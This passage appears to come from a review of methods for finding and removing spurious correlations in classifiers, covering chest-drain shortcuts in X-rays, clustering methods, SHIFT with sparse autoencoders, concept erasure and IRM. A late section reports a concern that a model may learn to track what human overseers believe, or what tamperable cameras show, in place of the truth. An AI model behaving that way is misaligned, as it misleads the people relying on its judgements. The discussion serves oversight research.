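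These results are theorems about the Gaussian model, and the formula also requires regularity conditions that Zhou and colleagues assume rather than derive. They prove that if environments can differ only in how the label affects the spurious features, no amount of data can identify the stable features unless such differences exist.

Their experiments fit the theory, though the Waterbirds results are harder to interpret. On artificial data, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of stable features correctly identified from 20% to 100%. On Waterbirds, IRM's worst-group accuracy rose from 74% to 86% between what they call low and high diversity, but standard training also improved, from 68% to 84%. The high-diversity data also had a weaker correlation between bird and background, which would help almost any method, so this isn't clear evidence that variety itself made the difference.

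Zhou and colleagues' other main result is that finding the stable features may be computationally hard even when the data identify them. In the problems they construct, a search through every candidate set would find the stable features from a manageable number of examples, but it would take exponential time. If 4 of 20 features are stable, there are 4,845 sets to try, and if 40 of 200 are stable, there are about 10⁴². They show that any efficient algorithm for these problems, meaning one whose running time grows only as a power of the problem's size, would contradict a hypothesis about a different task, in which a small predictive combination of features is hidden among many irrelevant ones.

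**The claim that no efficient algorithm exists therefore depends on the hypothesis, which nobody has proved.** Zhou and colleagues base it on the planted clique problem, where the task is to find a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random network. Researchers widely believe that problem is hard, but Zhou and colleagues say their hypothesis does not follow directly from known results about it. The difficulty also comes entirely from the hidden combination. They add a feature that varies between environments to turn the original task into one about spurious correlations, but the task would be just as hard without that feature.

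On small artificial problems, the best efficient method tested needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search. A better efficient method may exist for these problems, because they did not use the hard construction.

Many practical cases are probably much easier. Zhou and colleagues suggest computing each feature's correlation with the label in every environment and looking for features whose correlation changes. For the stable-shape digits, colour has a correlation of 0.6 in source A and 0.8 in source B, while shape has a correlation of 0.5 in both. Once somebody has recorded the source of each picture, a few lines of code can identify the unstable feature.

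## Chest drains in images of collapsed lungs: finding a group nobody labelled

A developer can check whether a feature's correlation with the label changes between environments only if someone has recorded the feature. In a large public collection of chest X-rays, nobody had recorded which patients already had a chest drain, and a classifier's accuracy depended heavily on whether they did. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) uses the term hidden stratification for the general problem, in which a class contains unlabelled subsets and a good overall score can hide poor performance on some of them.

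### The patients without a drain

A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, caused by air in the space around it. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain to let the air out. CXR-14 is a collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, labelled for 14 conditions. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined an existing network trained on this collection. Its AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87, close to the published figure for a well-known classifier.

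A radiologist on the team looked through the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain. The radiologist then labelled the test images for drains and found that 80% of the pneumothoraces had one.

| Measure | With a drain | Without a drain |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Pneumothoraces detected, if the threshold correctly clears half of the other patients | 99% | 85% |
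| Reports of pneumothorax that were correct | 90% | 60% |

At that threshold, the network missed 1% of the pneumothoraces with a drain and 15% of those without.

A drain is easy to see and, in this collection, a very good clue to the label. Seah (2021) notes that the same strong correlation exists in many public training sets, because drains are a common treatment. But patients get a drain only after a doctor has found the pneumothorax, so the network was best at finding cases that doctors already knew about. Patients who still need a diagnosis don't have a drain, and they are the ones in danger, because an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal while a treated one carries little further risk.

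The metal marker on the pneumonia X-rays stopped predicting the label at a new hospital. A chest drain would probably still predict it at any hospital that treats pneumothorax in the usual way, so comparing hospitals might never reveal that a classifier relies on drains. Testing on more patients from the same wards wouldn't help either, because most of them would have drains too.

Drains may not explain the whole gap. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out that small untreated pneumothoraces are subtle enough for radiologists to miss, so a network that ignored drains might still do worse on these patients.

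### Lists, audits and simple clustering

An expert can also find such groups by listing the important subtypes in advance and labelling them in the test data. This showed that a network that detected 98.1% of hip fractures overall detected only 91.1% of cervical fractures (those through the neck of the thigh bone) and 90.0% of subtle ones. But this method can find only the groups the expert thinks to list, and nobody had listed drains. Reviewing mistakes doesn't require a list, but the reviewer has to notice the pattern, which is hard if the group is rare.

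Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried to automate the search. They used the network's representations of the pneumothorax images to group similar images into two to five clusters, then looked for clusters with very different error rates. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error cluster.

The same procedure failed on MURA, a collection of bone and joint X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal". The network's AUC was 0.91 overall but 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. But these cases made up 12% of the high-error cluster and 8% of the low-error cluster, so a reviewer comparing the clusters would have had little reason to suspect that the network did worse on them.

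### GEORGE: clustering the representation

Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, turned this idea into a training method called GEORGE:

1. Train a network in the standard way, using only the class labels.
2. Within each class, compress the network's representations to fewer numbers and cluster them. The number of clusters is the one that best separates the images, with an extra search for small clusters.
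3. Train a new network with group DRO, treating the clusters as groups, and use accuracy in the worst cluster to decide when to stop.

The representation should contain information about the relevant groups, because a network's prediction depends only on its representation. If two groups with the same label had identically distributed representations, the network would be equally accurate on both. If it instead misclassifies 30% of one group and 5% of the other, the region of the representation space that leads to wrong answers must contain 30% of the first group and 5% of the second.

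But a difference of this kind need not form a neat cluster. Sohoni and colleagues' theory assumes that each group follows its own Gaussian distribution in a suitable feature space. Under that assumption, they prove that the method's excess worst-group loss shrinks with more data at the same rate as it would when training with the true groups, roughly 1/√n for n examples. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) also notes that training encourages networks to discard nuisance variation, such as differences in how a scanner took an image. Clustering may then miss a group defined by that variation, even if the network does somewhat worse on that group.

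The paper has two versions with different numbers, the 2020 conference paper and an April 2022 revision. The numbers below are worst-group accuracy for the birds and hair colour. For the skin lesions, which are classified as malignant or benign, they are the AUC when the only benign images included are of lesions that needed a biopsy.

| Task and version | Standard training | GEORGE | Group DRO with true groups |
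|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, 2020 | 63.3% | 76.2% | 90.7% |
| Hair colour (CelebA), 2020 | 41.1% | 52.4% | 85.9% |
| Hair colour (CelebA), 2022 | 40.3% | 53.7% | 89.3% |
| Skin lesions, 2020 | 0.872 | 0.881 | 0.876 |
| Skin lesions, 2022 | 0.875 | 0.876 | 0.875 |

In the abstract of the 2020 version, Sohoni and colleagues claim a gain of "up to 14 percentage points", though the largest gain in their main results is 12.9, on Waterbirds. The figure in the 2022 abstract is 22. It also comes from Waterbirds, where standard training reached 60.7% and GEORGE 83.3%, but in that comparison the researchers did not reweight the validation set to match the training proportions, so the rare groups had more influence on when training stopped. GEORGE still used no group labels, but that validation set was deliberately built with a larger share of the rare groups, which a developer who doesn't know the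 groups can't do.

The clusters did not separate the groups cleanly. In the 2022 version, one cluster contained at least 88% of the blond men in every trial, but blond men may have made up as little as 14% of it, compared with 6% of all blond people. For waterbirds on land, the corresponding figures were 91% and 19%. Clustering features from a separately pretrained network raised worst-group accuracy on hair colour to 87.3%, nearly as high as with the true groups. But these features worked less well than the original ones on the other datasets, and a developer without group labels has no sure way to tell which to use.

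Clusters can also reveal poor performance on a group before any retraining. In the 2022 version, the standard hair-colour network had an average accuracy of 95.7% but a worst-cluster accuracy of 56.7%. That gap is cause for concern, although the true worst-group accuracy was much lower still, at 40.3%.

### SpRAy: clustering explanations

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which clusters explanations of a network's predictions rather than the network's representations. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended signals from people.

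The explanations are heatmaps. A common way to compute them, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts with the network's output and works backwards, dividing each unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) × R_j

Here z_ij is the contribution of unit i to unit j in the next layer. If a unit has a relevance of 8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, the inputs receive relevances of 6 and 2. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, down to the pixels, which each receive a share of the output.

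SpRAy then measures how similar every pair of heatmaps is, links the similar ones into a network, and looks for groups with many links inside them and few between them. The user still has to choose the number of clusters, a decision that *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) calls critical. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) chose well-separated clusters and averaged the heatmaps in each to show what the classifier had focused on. For pneumothorax, SpRAy would ideally find one cluster of heatmaps that highlight the tube and another that highlight the edge of the lung.

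This only works if the network's reliance on a feature produces a consistent heatmap pattern that differs from the pattern for other images, and if a person can recognise what that pattern means.

### Supplying examples of a suspected concept

With Concept Correction, a developer who suspects that drains are the problem can supply example images that show them, instead of a group label for every training image. This requires less searching than clustering, but someone has to suspect drains first.

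One way to use such examples is a concept activation vector, a direction in the representation that corresponds to the concept. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe a version that, for a concept that is either present or absent, amounts to

v = average representation with the concept − average representation without it

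All the examples must come from the same class. If the images with drains all showed collapsed lungs and the images without drains all showed healthy lungs, v would represent both the drain and the collapse, and removing v would also remove signs of the disease.

Delzer and Bender tested two methods that use this direction. P-ClArC sets every image's value along v to the average for images without the concept. RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty for changing its output when the representation moves along v. Both assume that a single direction represents the concept and carries little legitimate information.

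One test was to recognise smiles in pictures that all had a watermark in the corner. The watermark was bold in half of the pictures of unsmiling people but in only 2% of those of smiling people, so one of the four groups, smiling people with a bold watermark, was rare. Worst-group accuracy was 1.0% with standard training, 14.3% with P-ClArC and 65.4% with RR-ClArC. But these experiments used a correct watermark label for every image, so they only show how well the methods work with perfect labels.

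### When the inferred labels are wrong

Delzer and Bender also repeated their experiments with labels from SpRAy. Most of their datasets had 1,000 images, with 10 in each rare group, because medical researchers often have little data. They outlined most clusters by hand on a two-dimensional map, since automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels.

SpRAy worked well on artificial pictures of a square, where the spurious feature was the brightness of the background. It did much worse on another version of the smile task, with two rare groups, where the watermark was usually bold for smiling people and faint for everyone else. It placed 30 images in the group of unsmiling people with a bold watermark, but only 6 of them (20%) belonged there, and it missed 4 other images that did. About 96% of the labels across all 1,000 images were right, but putting every image in a common group would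 have been right 98% of the time.

For hair colour, where the spurious feature was sex, they couldn't obtain usable labels. SpRAy often grouped the photographs by background colour instead. On images of breast-cancer tissue, where the spurious feature was a tint that differed between two hospitals, it picked out a black bar that appeared in a few images of healthy tissue. These clusters were wrong for the experiment, but the network may well have been using both features, and nobody had the labels to check whether it was.

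The table gives worst-group accuracy after correction, first with the true labels and then with SpRAy's. In the last row, the network had to classify ovarian follicles by maturity but could use size as a shortcut.

| Task | No correction | Group DRO | Last-layer retraining | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiles, two rare groups | 7.3% | 4.8%, 40.8% | 34.1%, 18.8% | 27.6%, 34.6% | 32.6%, 12.6% |
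| Cancer tissue, one rare group | 42.1% | 75.6%, 38.6% | 60.5%, 57.5% | 65.3%, 32.2% | 54.9%, 34.7% |
| Follicles | 48.1% | 66.7%, 59.3% | 70.8%, 66.7% | 66.7%, 66.7% | 66.7%, 45.8% |

On the cancer images, all four methods helped when they had true labels, but with SpRAy's labels three of them gave worse results for the worst group than no correction did. More surprisingly, on the smile images group DRO did far better with SpRAy's poor labels than with the true ones. Delzer and Bender attribute such swings to the validation sets, which had only two images from each rare group, so any single result is weak evidence.

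The comparison is also biased in SpRAy's favor. It leaves out the datasets where SpRAy produced no usable labels, and Delzer and Bender knew which feature they were looking for when they adjusted its settings. They doubt that someone without that knowledge would find the same clusters.

The method that did best overall in their study needed no group labels. It edits each image until the network's prediction changes, and a teacher then judges whether the correct label has changed too. If the edit only made the watermark bolder, the method adds the edited image to the training set with its original label. The teacher in these experiments was a network trained on balanced data, but in practice it would have to be an expert with time to judge many edited images.

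### Sorting by difficulty

*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) builds the search for groups into the classifier. Its neural classification tree first learns the classes, then splits each class into an "easy" branch for the training images it classified correctly and a "hard" branch for those it misclassified. It trains new final layers for the branches and can repeat the split. The finished classifier reports a branch with each prediction, so a user can see whether a new image resembles the hard cases.

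The reasoning is close to that of Just Train Twice. Suppose a spurious feature matches the label in a share ρ of the images, and the network follows that feature except in a small share ε. Then the proportion of its mistakes that come from the rare groups is

(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)]

With ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, this is 0.049/0.068, or about 72%. Results from real networks can differ from this calculation. In the error set that Liu and colleagues collected on Waterbirds, the proportion was about 46%.

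| Rare group | Share that reached its class's hard branch |
|---|---|
| Landbirds on water | 82.2% |
| Waterbirds on land | 74.4% |
| Blond men | 73.3% |
| Benign skin lesions without a coloured patch | 47.3% |

Blond women may well outnumber blond men in the hard branch, even if a high share of the men went there. Only 74.2% of blond women stayed in the easy branch, and the training data has more than 16 times as many blond women as blond men.

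The classifier's worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on hair colour, well above GEORGE's 76.2% and 53.7%. Garg and colleagues also list published results of 92.5% and 84.4% for ExMap, a newer method that clusters heatmaps as SpRAy does. Clustering heatmaps can evidently work when there are more than ten examples of a rare group to learn from.

Garg and colleagues' main condition is that the rare group must be hard to learn. Pneumothoraces without drains probably meet it. A rare group with an easy shortcut of its own would not, because the network would classify those images correctly and send them to the easy branch.

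### Deciding what a cluster means

All these methods produce candidate groups, and some will differ in accuracy only by chance. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-100, a set of everyday photos whose broad categories each contain five narrower ones. When they shuffled the narrow labels at random within each broad category, accuracy still varied between the resulting groups, though the variance was 66% lower on average. So a difference in accuracy between two clusters should be compared with the differences between random groups before anyone acts on it.

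If the difference is real, someone who knows the subject has to work out its cause. About half of the benign skin-lesion images, for example, contain a brightly coloured patch, which makes them easy to classify. In 70% of trials in the 2022 version, GEORGE also separated the benign images without a patch into further clusters, and in one of these at least 77% of the lesions had needed a biopsy. The patch is an artefact, and a developer would want the classifier to work without it. The biopsied lesions, however, are difficult even for doctors, and making the classifier treat them like the others could erase differences a doctor needs to see. Sohoni and colleagues therefore suggest a separate decision threshold for them. Discovering this group was more useful than retraining, which barely helped it even with the true labels.

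Labelling errors were part of the problem in MURA. A radiologist who reviewed the images found that only 60% of the cases of degenerative joint disease had originally been labelled abnormal. A method that gives more weight to images where the network's prediction differs from the label would push the network towards repeating these errors, so the sensible response is to correct the labels.

Even if a cluster contains mostly women or mostly older patients, sex or age may not be the cause. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) warns that performance gaps between demographic groups can arise because the groups have different mixes of conditions, so it tests every group on the same mix. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found an example in pneumothorax. Networks performed significantly differently on men and women, and the share of patients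 with drains also differed between the sexes. When the researchers balanced the data by drain, the difference in performance was no longer significant, and they concluded that the drain shortcut had caused much of it. A developer who saw only the original gap might have tried to make the network ignore sex, and the network could have continued to rely on drains.

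## Biographies, occupation and gender: choosing by inspection which features to remove

Written text often reveals gender through words such as "she" or "Mr", which are easier to spot than a hospital's traces in an X-ray. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) deleted such words from online biographies and found that a good deal of information about gender remained.

### Deleting the pronouns

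"Bias in Bios" collected 397,340 biographies by searching a public archive of web pages for lines that began with a name followed by a phrase like "is a nurse". The biographies covered 28 occupations, ranging from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers. The classifier had to predict the occupation from the rest of the biography. The paper inferred each person's gender from the pronouns, and acknowledges that recording only two values leaves some people out.

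A simple word-count classifier recognised 71% of the male surgeons but only 54.5% of the female surgeons. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but 11.6% of those the classifier correctly identified, so a recruiter who relied on it would see a smaller share of women than the profession has. Across occupations, the classifier tended to do better on whichever gender was in the majority. This is a reason to keep gender out of the prediction, even though gender helps predict occupation in these data.

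De-Arteaga and colleagues then deleted first names and a list of words such as "he", "her" and "mrs". Overall accuracy stayed about the same and the gaps between men and women shrank, but they were still very large for some occupations. New classifiers could still predict gender from the remaining text, with 65.5% accuracy using word counts and 68.2% using a neural network. Guessing would have given 50%, because this test had equal numbers of men and women in each occupation. The network that predicted occupation also gave more weight to the word "women" once the pronouns were gone. The researchers compare this to blind orchestra auditions, which need a carpet as well as a curtain because the sound of a musician's shoes can reveal their gender.

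A longer list of forbidden words would not solve the problem. Many words correlate with gender, and some of them may describe the work itself, since men and women may have different specialities within an occupation.

### A training set without exceptions

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used the same biographies for a much harder task. Their training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could label every example correctly using either gender or the work described.

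Gender labels would not help here because they would duplicate the occupation labels. Group DRO would have no female professors to give more weight to, and Just Train Twice could not find exceptions to the gender rule because there are none. This is an extreme case, but something similar can happen when each class comes from a different source, for example if one hospital supplies nearly all the pneumonia cases.

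Marks and colleagues averaged the representations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, over all the words in a biography, then fitted a linear classifier to the averages. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The classifier's predictions on it matched the person's occupation 61.9% of the time and the person's gender 87.4%.

These two numbers are enough to work out what went wrong. For a male professor or a female nurse, a prediction matches both occupation and gender or neither. For a female professor or a male nurse, it matches exactly one of them. If a is the accuracy on occupation in the first half of the test set and b the accuracy in the second half, then

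(a + b)/2 = 0.619 and (a + 1 − b)/2 = 0.874

This gives a = 0.993 and b = 0.245. The classifier was correct for over 99% of the people who fitted the pattern in the training data, but for only about a quarter of those who didn't.

### Sparse autoencoders

To find out what a classifier relies on, one can look at its internal numbers, but a single number in a language model's representation often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that rewrites a representation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

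x = f₁(x)v₁ + f₂(x)v₂ + … + b + ε(x)

Here x is the original representation, each v is a fixed direction that stands for one feature, and each f(x) is the strength of that feature for this input, which is usually zero. The constant b is the same for every input, and ε(x) is whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖ + λ Σ |fᵢ(x)|

where x̂ is the reconstruction, meaning everything in the sum except ε(x). The first term penalizes inaccurate reconstructions and the second penalizes using many features at once, with λ setting the balance between them.

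Suppose at some point in a biography, a feature for female pronouns has strength 4 and a feature for health care has strength 2. The representation is then 4v₁ + 2v₂ plus the constant and the error. Setting the first strength to zero removes 4v₁ and leaves 2v₂ unchanged.

Marks and colleagues trained autoencoders for each layer of Pythia-70M, with 64 times as many features as the representation has numbers. They used about 2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from the Pile, a large, general text collection, with no labels for occupation or gender. The reconstructions failed to capture 1% to 15% of the variance.

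The method is only useful if people can tell what the features mean. Volunteers rated the features that most influenced the biography classifier 81.5 out of 100 for interpretability, compared with 36.0 for the most influential individual neurons. The volunteers were machine-learning researchers, so other people's ratings might be lower or more varied.

### SHIFT: switching off 55 features

The method that Marks and colleagues propose is called SHIFT, and it has four steps.

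1. Find the features that drive the classifier. The effect of a feature is the change in the classifier's loss when its strength is set to zero. Running the model again for every feature would take too long, so they estimate the effect from the slope of the loss at ten points between the feature's actual strength and zero. In this case, 67 features had an effect above their threshold.
2. Have a person judge each feature. The person reads the passages from the Pile that activate it most strongly, and looks at which words it makes the language model more likely to produce. The researchers judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant to occupation. One of these responded to female-related words in biographies of women and made "husband" and "née" more likely. They kept another that responded to words such as "RN" and "nurse".
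3. Set the strength of the irrelevant features to zero.
4. Retrain the last layer, if necessary, on the original training set of male professors and female nurses.

| Classifier | Matches occupation | Matches gender | Worst-group accuracy on occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before SHIFT | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After switching off 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After retraining the last layer | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
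| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

After retraining, the classifier was as accurate on average as one trained on balanced data, though its worst-group accuracy was still 2.9 points lower.

Retraining on the same one-sided data helped because most of the information about gender was gone before retraining began, so the last layer could reduce its loss mainly by relying on occupation. On Waterbirds, retraining the last layer required balanced groups, because the background was still in the representation and the last layer would otherwise have used it again.

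By the same calculation as before, giving up gender raised accuracy on female professors and male nurses from 24.5% to 91.1% but lowered accuracy on male professors and female nurses from 99.3% to 95.1%. A developer who compared the two classifiers on new biographies like those in the training set would therefore have chosen the one that relied on gender.

Marks and colleagues also tried selecting the features with labels instead of human judgement. They switched off the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender on the balanced data. Average accuracy was again 88.5%, but worst-group accuracy was 62.9%, compared with 76.0% when a person chose the features without those labels. Switching off 55 individual neurons chosen the same way gave a worst-group accuracy of 41.5%.

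Another alternative, concept bottleneck probing, requires a person to list relevant concepts in advance. The researchers chose 20 words, including "hospital" and "tenure", and gave the classifier only the similarity between each biography and each word. The classifier's average accuracy was 83.3% and its worst-group accuracy was 67.7%.

### Erasing gender with gender labels

Concept erasure is a more established approach. It alters a representation so that a classifier can no longer read a chosen concept from it. One widely used method is LEACE, which aims for linear guardedness: no linear classifier can predict the concept from the altered representation any better than by giving everyone the same prediction. As He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, explain, this holds exactly when the average representation is the same in both groups:

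E[X′ | woman] = E[X′ | man]

LEACE makes the two groups' average representations equal with the smallest possible average squared change. It rescales the representation to vary equally in every direction, removes the direction that separates the two averages, and then reverses the rescaling. The result is weaker than marginal invariance, because two groups can have the same average and still be distributed differently, so a nonlinear classifier may still recover the group attribute.

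LEACE needs gender labels to find the direction to remove, although the fitted function can then process examples without labels (*LEACE*, 2023). Even perfect gender labels would not help in the professor and nurse task, because all the women are nurses and all the men are professors. Making the averages equal for women and men therefore also makes them equal for nurses and professors, and a linear classifier trained on the result could do no better than guess the occupation. Fitting LEACE to a more varied set of biographies could avoid this, but a developer who had such a set with labels could train the classifier on it directly.

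He and colleagues prove that a conflict remains when the association is weaker. Suppose an eraser has made the average representation the same for women and men within each occupation: m₁ for nurses and m₀ for professors. The difference between the overall averages for women and men is then

β(m₁ − m₀)

where β is the share of women who are nurses minus the share of men who are. If 80% of the women and 20% of the men are nurses, β is 0.6. Unless β is zero, the overall averages can be equal only if m₁ = m₀, and then no linear classifier can tell nurses from professors. An eraser that preserves any linear information about occupation must therefore leave gender linearly readable either overall or within an occupation.

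He and colleagues found this in chest X-rays, where the label was pneumothorax and the concept to erase was the chest drain. After LEACE, a classifier could still detect the drain among patients with the same diagnosis. Their version equalises the averages within each diagnosis instead, and recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy lost with LEACE. But it needs examples of every combination of label and concept, so nobody could fit it to a dataset with no female professors.

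### Does feature removal work elsewhere?

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) repeated the professor and nurse task with two larger language models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The table gives accuracy on occupation.

| Classifier | Gemma-2-2B, average | Gemma-2-2B, worst group | Gemma-2-9B, average | Gemma-2-9B, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
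| Standard training | 69.6% | 4.1% | 70.8% | 23.4% |
| SHIFT without retraining | 72.8% | 43.7% | 77.1% | 67.9% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 94.2% | 92.4% | 96.0% | 90.3% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 90.1% | 86.8% | 94.7% | 91.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 95.1% | 91.7% | 95.7% | 90.5% |

Switching off features reduced how often the classifiers' predictions matched gender to 51.6% and 52.8%, so they had largely stopped following gender. But they had also become rather poor at recognising occupations and needed retraining to correct this. On Pythia-70M, most of the improvement came before retraining.

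The simpler method of listing relevant concepts also did much better on the larger models. On Gemma-2-9B, its worst-group accuracy was slightly higher than SHIFT's. The case for inspecting features is therefore weaker than it looked on Pythia-70M, at least when the relevant concepts are as easy to list as they are for nurses and professors.

Yin and colleagues also propose a faster way to find candidate features, by fitting a regression that sets most features' coefficients to zero. On the largest model, their procedure took 125 seconds with retraining, compared with 1,056 for SHIFT. Neither figure includes the time needed to inspect the features, which they still did by hand.

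SHIFT can also fail if the autoencoder has no feature for part of the unwanted signal, because that part can't be switched off and the retrained last layer can still use it. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) kept only 4,096 of the 32,768 features in each autoencoder for Pythia-70M. Worst-group accuracy was then 48.6% after SHIFT's feature removal and 57.1% after retraining.

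Muhamed and colleagues also improved the full autoencoders by training them further on biography-like text, which they retrieved from the Pile using just five biographies as a guide. Worst-group accuracy rose from 76.0% to 88.5% without retraining, but by only half a point with retraining. Part of the larger gain may come from how they chose the features. They used labelled balanced data, while the 76.0% is identical to the figure that Marks and colleagues obtained when they chose features by human judgement.

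In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) tried to replace human inspection with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which rated how closely each feature was related to gender and to occupation. They measured its agreement with human ratings by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. After they adjusted the instructions, kappa was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for occupation. The model also tended to miss real connections, so someone relying on its ratings in SHIFT could switch off a feature that matters to occupation.

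Karvonen and colleagues wanted a quick way to compare autoencoders, so they scored each one by the share of the possible improvement that it achieved:

S = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy with balanced training − accuracy before)

For the original experiment without retraining, S is (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, obtained far lower scores on four pairs of occupations. Their best score was 0.066 for professors and nurses and 0.013 for architects and journalists. However, they removed only 20 features from one layer of Pythia-70M, and chose them by their contribution to a separate gender classifier instead of by inspection. Their result therefore doesn't refute the original, but it shows that removing a few features strongly related to gender may achieve very little.

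### Invariant risk minimization on the same biographies

If the training data contain some exceptions, a developer can try invariant risk minimization (IRM), which looks for features whose relationship with the label stays the same across environments. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, tested it on ten pairs of occupations from the biographies, each with a mostly male occupation and a mostly female one. They built two training environments, in which 99% and 80% of people had the gender typical of their occupation. In the test data they reversed the link between gender and occupation, so relying on gender would give the wrong answer.

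Average accuracy on these reversed data rose from 43.4% with standard training to 78.8% with IRM, and it rose for every pair. For physicians and nurses, it rose from 35.0% to 83.6%. Attorneys and paralegals were the hardest pair, and accuracy for them rose from 8.4% to 47.1%, still slightly worse than guessing.

Standard training did worst on occupations with similar biographies. It averaged 28.3% on the five most similar pairs of occupations and 58.4% on the five least similar. This is plausible because gender is a more useful clue when descriptions of the work don't differ much.

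These are good results, but Grunenwald and colleagues needed gender labels to build the environments, and they needed data with exceptions to the link between gender and occupation. If every professor were male and every nurse female, gender would always match occupation, however they divided the training set. IRM would then have no difference to detect and would behave like standard training. It is also unclear how well the approach would work with environments not designed for the purpose. The researchers leave this to future work and cite an earlier study in which IRM gave limited benefits when the environments were natural genres of text.

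### Two classifiers that agree on everything

Samuel Marks, who led the work on SHIFT, sees the professor and nurse task as a simple case of a wider problem. Suppose two classifiers give the same answer for every input in the available data:

C₁(x) = C₂(x) for all x in D_a

Suppose two classifiers agree on every input in D_a but disagree on some inputs outside it, and only one works as intended. Marks calls such classifiers behaviourally identical. The problem is to tell which one works as intended without any labelled examples on which they differ.

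Comparing the two classifiers' outputs on D_a cannot help a developer choose between them, and the impossibility theorem for the coloured digits rules out learning which to choose from the pooled labels and inputs. But the classifiers may compute their outputs differently, and SHIFT uses that difference. In the hard version of the problem, the developer has no inputs from outside D_a except unrelated text. In the relaxed version, the developer also has unlabelled inputs on which the classifiers disagree. DivDis needs such inputs and labels for a few of them.

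Marks is mainly concerned with AI systems whose outputs people cannot reliably check. For example, one classifier might judge whether a statement is true, and another whether smart humans would think it is true. The two always agree on easy statements, but the second repeats human mistakes on difficult ones.

He expects SHIFT to fail in this case. A person would have to distinguish a feature for "true" from a feature for "true according to smart humans" by reading the passages that activate each one. If the person can judge only easy statements, the two features will look the same. Judging the features would then be as hard as judging the classifier's outputs. Pronoun features are easier to judge, because anyone can see that a feature responds to "she".

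Marks suggests two ways forward. One is to interpret a feature by its connections to other features as well as by the text that activates it. The other is to look for cases where the unwanted feature is easy to recognise. For example, a classifier might judge whether the contents of a vault are safe, or only whether the security cameras show them as safe. The two judgements agree as long as nobody tampers with the cameras. A person who finds that the classifier always relies on features about cameras has good reason to be suspicious, even if they cannot check the vault.

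### Did the Pile supply the missing examples?

SHIFT used no biographies, labelled or unlabelled, beyond the training set. But the autoencoders learned from the Pile, and the researchers used passages from it to interpret the features. One reader objected that the Pile must contain plenty of text about female professors and male nurses, which in the reader's view makes the experiment closer to the relaxed version of the problem.

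Marks replied that the biographies in the training set would probably have been enough to interpret the features. If a feature responded only to female pronouns, a person would notice this even if every woman in the text was a nurse. The person couldn't rule out that the feature responds to female pronouns only when they refer to nurses, but Marks considers that far-fetched. He concedes that such alternatives could be a more serious problem with larger models and subtler behaviour.

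This is a reasonable answer about interpretation, but the autoencoder also has to learn separate features for gender and occupation. Even the one-sided biographies might let it do this to some extent, because "she" and "hospital" are different words in different places. In later layers, though, where the model combines information from the whole passage, an autoencoder that saw only female nurses might well learn a single feature for both. The experiments by Muhamed and colleagues show that results depend heavily on which features the autoencoder contains. To settle the dispute, someone could train the autoencoders only on male professors and female nurses and then repeat SHIFT, though the language model would still have learned from more varied text.

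### Where the choice of attribute enters

A person using SHIFT doesn't have to suspect beforehand that gender matters, because they could notice that most of the 67 features were about pronouns, names and husbands. LEACE requires existing gender labels, and Grunenwald and colleagues also needed them to build their environments.

However, the list of features doesn't determine which ones to remove. If the task had been to identify gender, the training biographies and their labels would have been the same, with 0 for every male professor and 1 for every female nurse. The classifier and its 67 features would also have been the same. But the person inspecting the features would have kept the one that promotes "née" and switched off the one that responds to "RN". In SHIFT, a person therefore chooses the attribute in the second step, by deciding which features are relevant to the task.

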